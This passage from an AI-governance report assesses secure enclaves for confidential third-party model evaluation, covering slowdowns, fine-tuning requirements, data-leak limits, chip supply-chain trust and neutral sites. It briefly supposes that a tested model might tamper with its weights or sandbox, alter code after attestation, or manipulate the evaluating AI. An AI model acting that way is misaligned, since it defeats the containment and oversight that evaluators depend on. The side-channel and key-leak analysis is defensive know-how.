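Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wants to use enclaves to give evaluators deeper access to models. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already argued that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. In Pour Demain's design, evaluators never receive the weights, but inside the enclave they can record activations, change them to steer the model, see which specialised parts of the network handle each word, and calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output. A further layer of software controls and records everything that leaves the enclave.

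*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a feasibility test of part of this design. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. The test used GLM-5.1, a model from the same family as the GLM-5.2 that CAISI downloaded. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion weights, which were spread over eight GPUs, and is far larger than any model in the OpenMined pilots.

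The enclave slowed the measurements by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. It encrypts all traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which adds a small delay to each exchange. Ordinary use needs few exchanges, because the GPU can replay a recorded sequence of operations on a single command. The tool that copies out activations doesn't work during a replay, so the main processor has to issue hundreds of separate commands for every token, each with its own delay.

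Those percentages compare slow runs with each other. In the article's detailed timings, a job took 0.445 seconds in the fast mode outside an enclave and 2.168 seconds inside one with the measuring tool, nearly five times as long. Most of the slowdown comes from giving up the fast mode, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost speed. An evaluator can probably tolerate the delay anyway.

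*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a similar system. It calls the underlying enclave technology production-ready, but says developers still have to build and test the measuring layer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those that exist.

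### What fine-tuning and adaptive testing would require

None of these trials fine-tuned a model or let testers adapt their methods to coax out more ability:

| | OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic | Google, AVERI and Singapore | Pour Demain and Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private) | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights |
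| Test | 5 biology questions | Private prompts about harmful content | Measurements of internal signals |
| GPUs | One | One | Eight |
| Extra running time | Not the aim of the test | Not measured | 33 to 38 per cent |
| Fine-tuning | No | None reported | None reported |
| Adaptive elicitation | No | None reported | None reported |

Size is one obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the hardware must also store gradients and running averages. That comes to 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s, all inside enclaves and joined by encrypted links. The testers could instead train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which takes much less memory but may bring out less ability. Trask and colleagues name clusters of linked machines as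 their next milestone.

Approval is harder to scale. If every change of method took another 28-minute call, a team that changed its method 200 times would spend more than 93 hours on calls, and the host would learn something about the method from each one. It would be better to approve in advance one general training program that accepts any examples and settings the testers send in encrypted form. The host could then read the program but not the examples, so it would have no way of knowing whether they taught the model to break into networks or to recite confidential text from its training data.

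Hacking tests raise a further difficulty, because the model needs a command line and machines to attack. A command line can run almost any program, including the unknown ones that the approved list is meant to keep out. The attack would have to take place in a separate sealed area with no outside connection, which both sides would also have to vet.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also contain a dangerous model, because if the model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose, so the check would have to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. The hashes also describe the software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in later might change the code after the enclave had issued its attestation, and a model with command-line access might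 be able to do the same.

Scher and Thiergart accept that enclaves could support this kind of open-ended testing, but expect that specifying which code to approve and what the evaluators may see would be very complex. They suggest handing the adaptive work to an AI system that both governments have built and trust. It would read the failed runs, write new training examples, fine-tune the model again and report only the final score. They estimate that AI systems of this general kind are one to four years away, and rate their feasibility as medium. They also warn that a system capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and that the model under test might manipulate it.

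### How much can leak through a small answer?

The simplest way to protect the weights is to limit how much data can leave the enclave. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry that out in a little over 13 minutes. With a limit of 1 megabyte a day, it would take more than 2,700 years.

A simple device on the cable could enforce the limit, so it doesn't have to depend on the enclave's own software. Engineers from both sides could take the device apart far more easily than a GPU. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between groups of chips for a different purpose, to stop them from joining a large training run, and think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

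A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit each time. In general, *n* answers with *k* possible values each reveal at most

*n* log₂ *k* bits.

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can reveal less than 7 bits of information, and separate pass-or-fail results for 200 tasks can reveal 200 bits. Nobody could extract the weights this way, since it would take over 250 years even at 1,000 yes-or-no answers a second. But many valuable secrets are much smaller than the weights. The table assumes four bytes of text per token and 4,000 bytes per training example.

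| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each of 200 tasks | 25 bytes | 2 seconds |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 of the testers' training examples | 8 megabytes | 8 days |
| The log of one attempt using 10 million tokens | 40 megabytes | 40 days |
| Logs of 500 such attempts | 20 gigabytes | 55 years |
| A trillion weights | 1 terabyte | Over 2,700 years |

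The encryption key is the most worrying entry. Suppose the testing state has intercepted an encrypted copy of the weights on their way into the enclave. If a hidden flaw let it learn one bit of the key from each yes-or-no answer, 256 answers would reveal a 256-bit key and let it decrypt the whole model. So no program that affects the output should have access to the key. Facts about the model's design can also be leaked in a few bits. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that outsiders can work out the width of some networks from the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word.

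The same limit protects the testers poorly. At 1 megabyte a day, the host's weights would take millennia to leak, but the testers' training examples could leak to the host in just over a week. The channel to the host would need a much lower limit, perhaps a few bytes for the entire test.

Adaptive testers would also have to wait 40 days for the log of a single long attempt at 1 megabyte a day. They could ask for short extracts or let an AI system inside the enclave summarise the failures, though a summary is also a channel that somebody could misuse.

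These calculations cover only the intended output. An enclave can also leak information through the time it takes to answer or the pattern of messages between its chips. A channel of one bit a second would leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. Trask and colleagues' account of the 2024 pilot lists such leaks as a research problem for larger clusters. A treaty could require the enclave to deliver its result at a fixed time, even if it finished early.

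### Who makes the chip, and who has it in the building?

In the Google pilots, the evaluators were safe as long as the company running the machine and the company that made the chip didn't work together against them. Relying on that is reasonable for a business choosing a cloud provider, but not for a state whose rival can give orders to both companies.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a dishonest administrator, somebody with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Enclaves help against the other customer and make attacks by an administrator harder. But their makers' security promises explicitly exclude physical attacks and attacks through the supply chain, including those by states. ANSSI concludes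 that the technology isn't secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

Researchers have repeatedly published ways to extract secrets from enclaves. ANSSI also notes that no enclave of this kind has been through Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying secure products, which at the time had no profile covering them. The ICML paper is more favorable, concluding that enclaves are ready for production, but it considers a different attacker than ANSSI does. An evaluator under contract with a developer is unlikely to open the server and attach probes to its memory, whereas a host government with six months and a national laboratory might well do so.

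The processors and GPUs in the OpenMined and Google pilots came from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies. In a test between Washington and Beijing, the danger to each side would depend on whose chips ran the test and where:

| Model, chips and location | Danger to the testers' tasks | Danger to the host's weights |
|---|---|---|
| American model, American chips, in the United States | Washington controls the building and can put pressure on the makers | Low, unless the software leaks |
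| Chinese model, American chips, in China | Beijing can attack the hardware | Washington might have a back door in the chips, if data can get out |
| Chinese model, Chinese chips, in China | Beijing controls the building and can put pressure on the makers | Low, unless the software leaks |
| Either model, American chips, in a third country | The site's government can attack the hardware, and Washington may influence the makers | The same |

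The testers could also lose the ability to trust the score. Anyone with a copy of the manufacturer's keys could sign an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist. A host with those keys could receive the testers' tasks on an ordinary computer, read them, and return any score it chose with a valid signature. The testers would have revealed their methods and received a result no more reliable than one the host reported itself.

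Trask and colleagues argue that although the lowest layer of software inside the processor is secret, a cloud operator can't alter it to target one customer, because it is the same for every customer. This is true of an operator, but not of a state that can order a special batch of chips. The testers could make a special batch less useful by choosing the chips themselves from an ordinary warehouse, but that wouldn't help against stolen keys.

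An enclave also has to contain the right model. To check this, both sides can hash the weights during the test and compare the result with hashes of the weights the host uses elsewhere. The published accounts of the Google pilots don't describe such a comparison. It would require the host to run its everyday models in enclaves too, and it would miss a secret military copy on ordinary machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest tying the hash to a verified training run by repeating parts of the training and checking that they produce the same weights. They also describe secure records of every change to a model, which could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one.

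### Neutral sites, shared clusters and mathematical proofs

A neutral site would take physical access away from both rivals. A third country could house the machines, with guards from both sides. If the third country also ran the test, it could see everything and tell each side only what that side needed to know. *TRUCE* compares this arrangement with an enclave and notes that everyone then depends on the third party to protect the model and keep the questions out of its training. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy*, there is no technical obstacle to using a neutral intermediary, but model owners would probably resist losing control. Putting an enclave at the neutral site would hide most of the secrets from its staff, but both rivals would still have to trust whoever made the chips.

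Rivals could go further and build the machines together. Baker and colleagues say verification still lacks some infrastructure, including "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Their report sets out six separate layers of evidence for checking rules on AI activity involving thousands of chips. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A trusted cluster would repeat or analyse selected work from the main data centres, so it could be much smaller. The 200 H100s that could fine-tune a trillion-weight model are few enough to guard in one room.

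Before both sides could trust the chips in that room, engineers would have to solve several problems on the same list: open designs for the security features, enclosures that reveal or prevent tampering, and a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published design. A leading manufacturer would then have to adopt the designs. Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", but see an important advantage. Inspectors working in a shared data centre could fine-tune a model and study its internals directly, without waiting for someone to write a safe interface for each method. But they would also see more of the host's secrets, and would still need to confirm that the host had brought the right model.

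A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The host would publish a hash of its weights, run the test on its own computers, and prove that those weights gave the reported score. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the host has to see the questions to run them. *Ensuring mutual privacy* reviews two 2024 proposals for auditing AI with such proofs and finds that both let the model owner see the whole audit. It also reports no known work towards a cryptographic guarantee that a company isn't recording the prompts sent to its service. For now, these proofs suit a frozen protocol with public questions, where the testers have little to hide.

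The two surveys give some idea of how far away the various pieces are:

| Piece | What it would add | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking in an enclave that two models are the same | Proof that the host brought the right model | Medium feasibility, 1 to 4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | Protection against the machine's operator | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
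| New AI chips, if current ones have flaws that nobody can repair | Resistance to state attackers | Several years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Trusted clusters | A machine that neither side controls alone | No date; still to be built (Baker and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge audits that also hide the questions | No need to trust hardware | No date; no known work (*Ensuring mutual privacy*) |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimate of one to four years in November 2024, so it runs from late 2025 to late 2028. They also assumed strong political support for the work, which it hasn't had. The Google pilots show progress in running another party's private model in an enclave, but the evaluators trusted Google with part of the checking. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been peer reviewed, expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until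 researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. They recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts to break the designs. The pilots so far have tested whether organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, and no published account describes a hostile team trying to steal the weights or the prompts.
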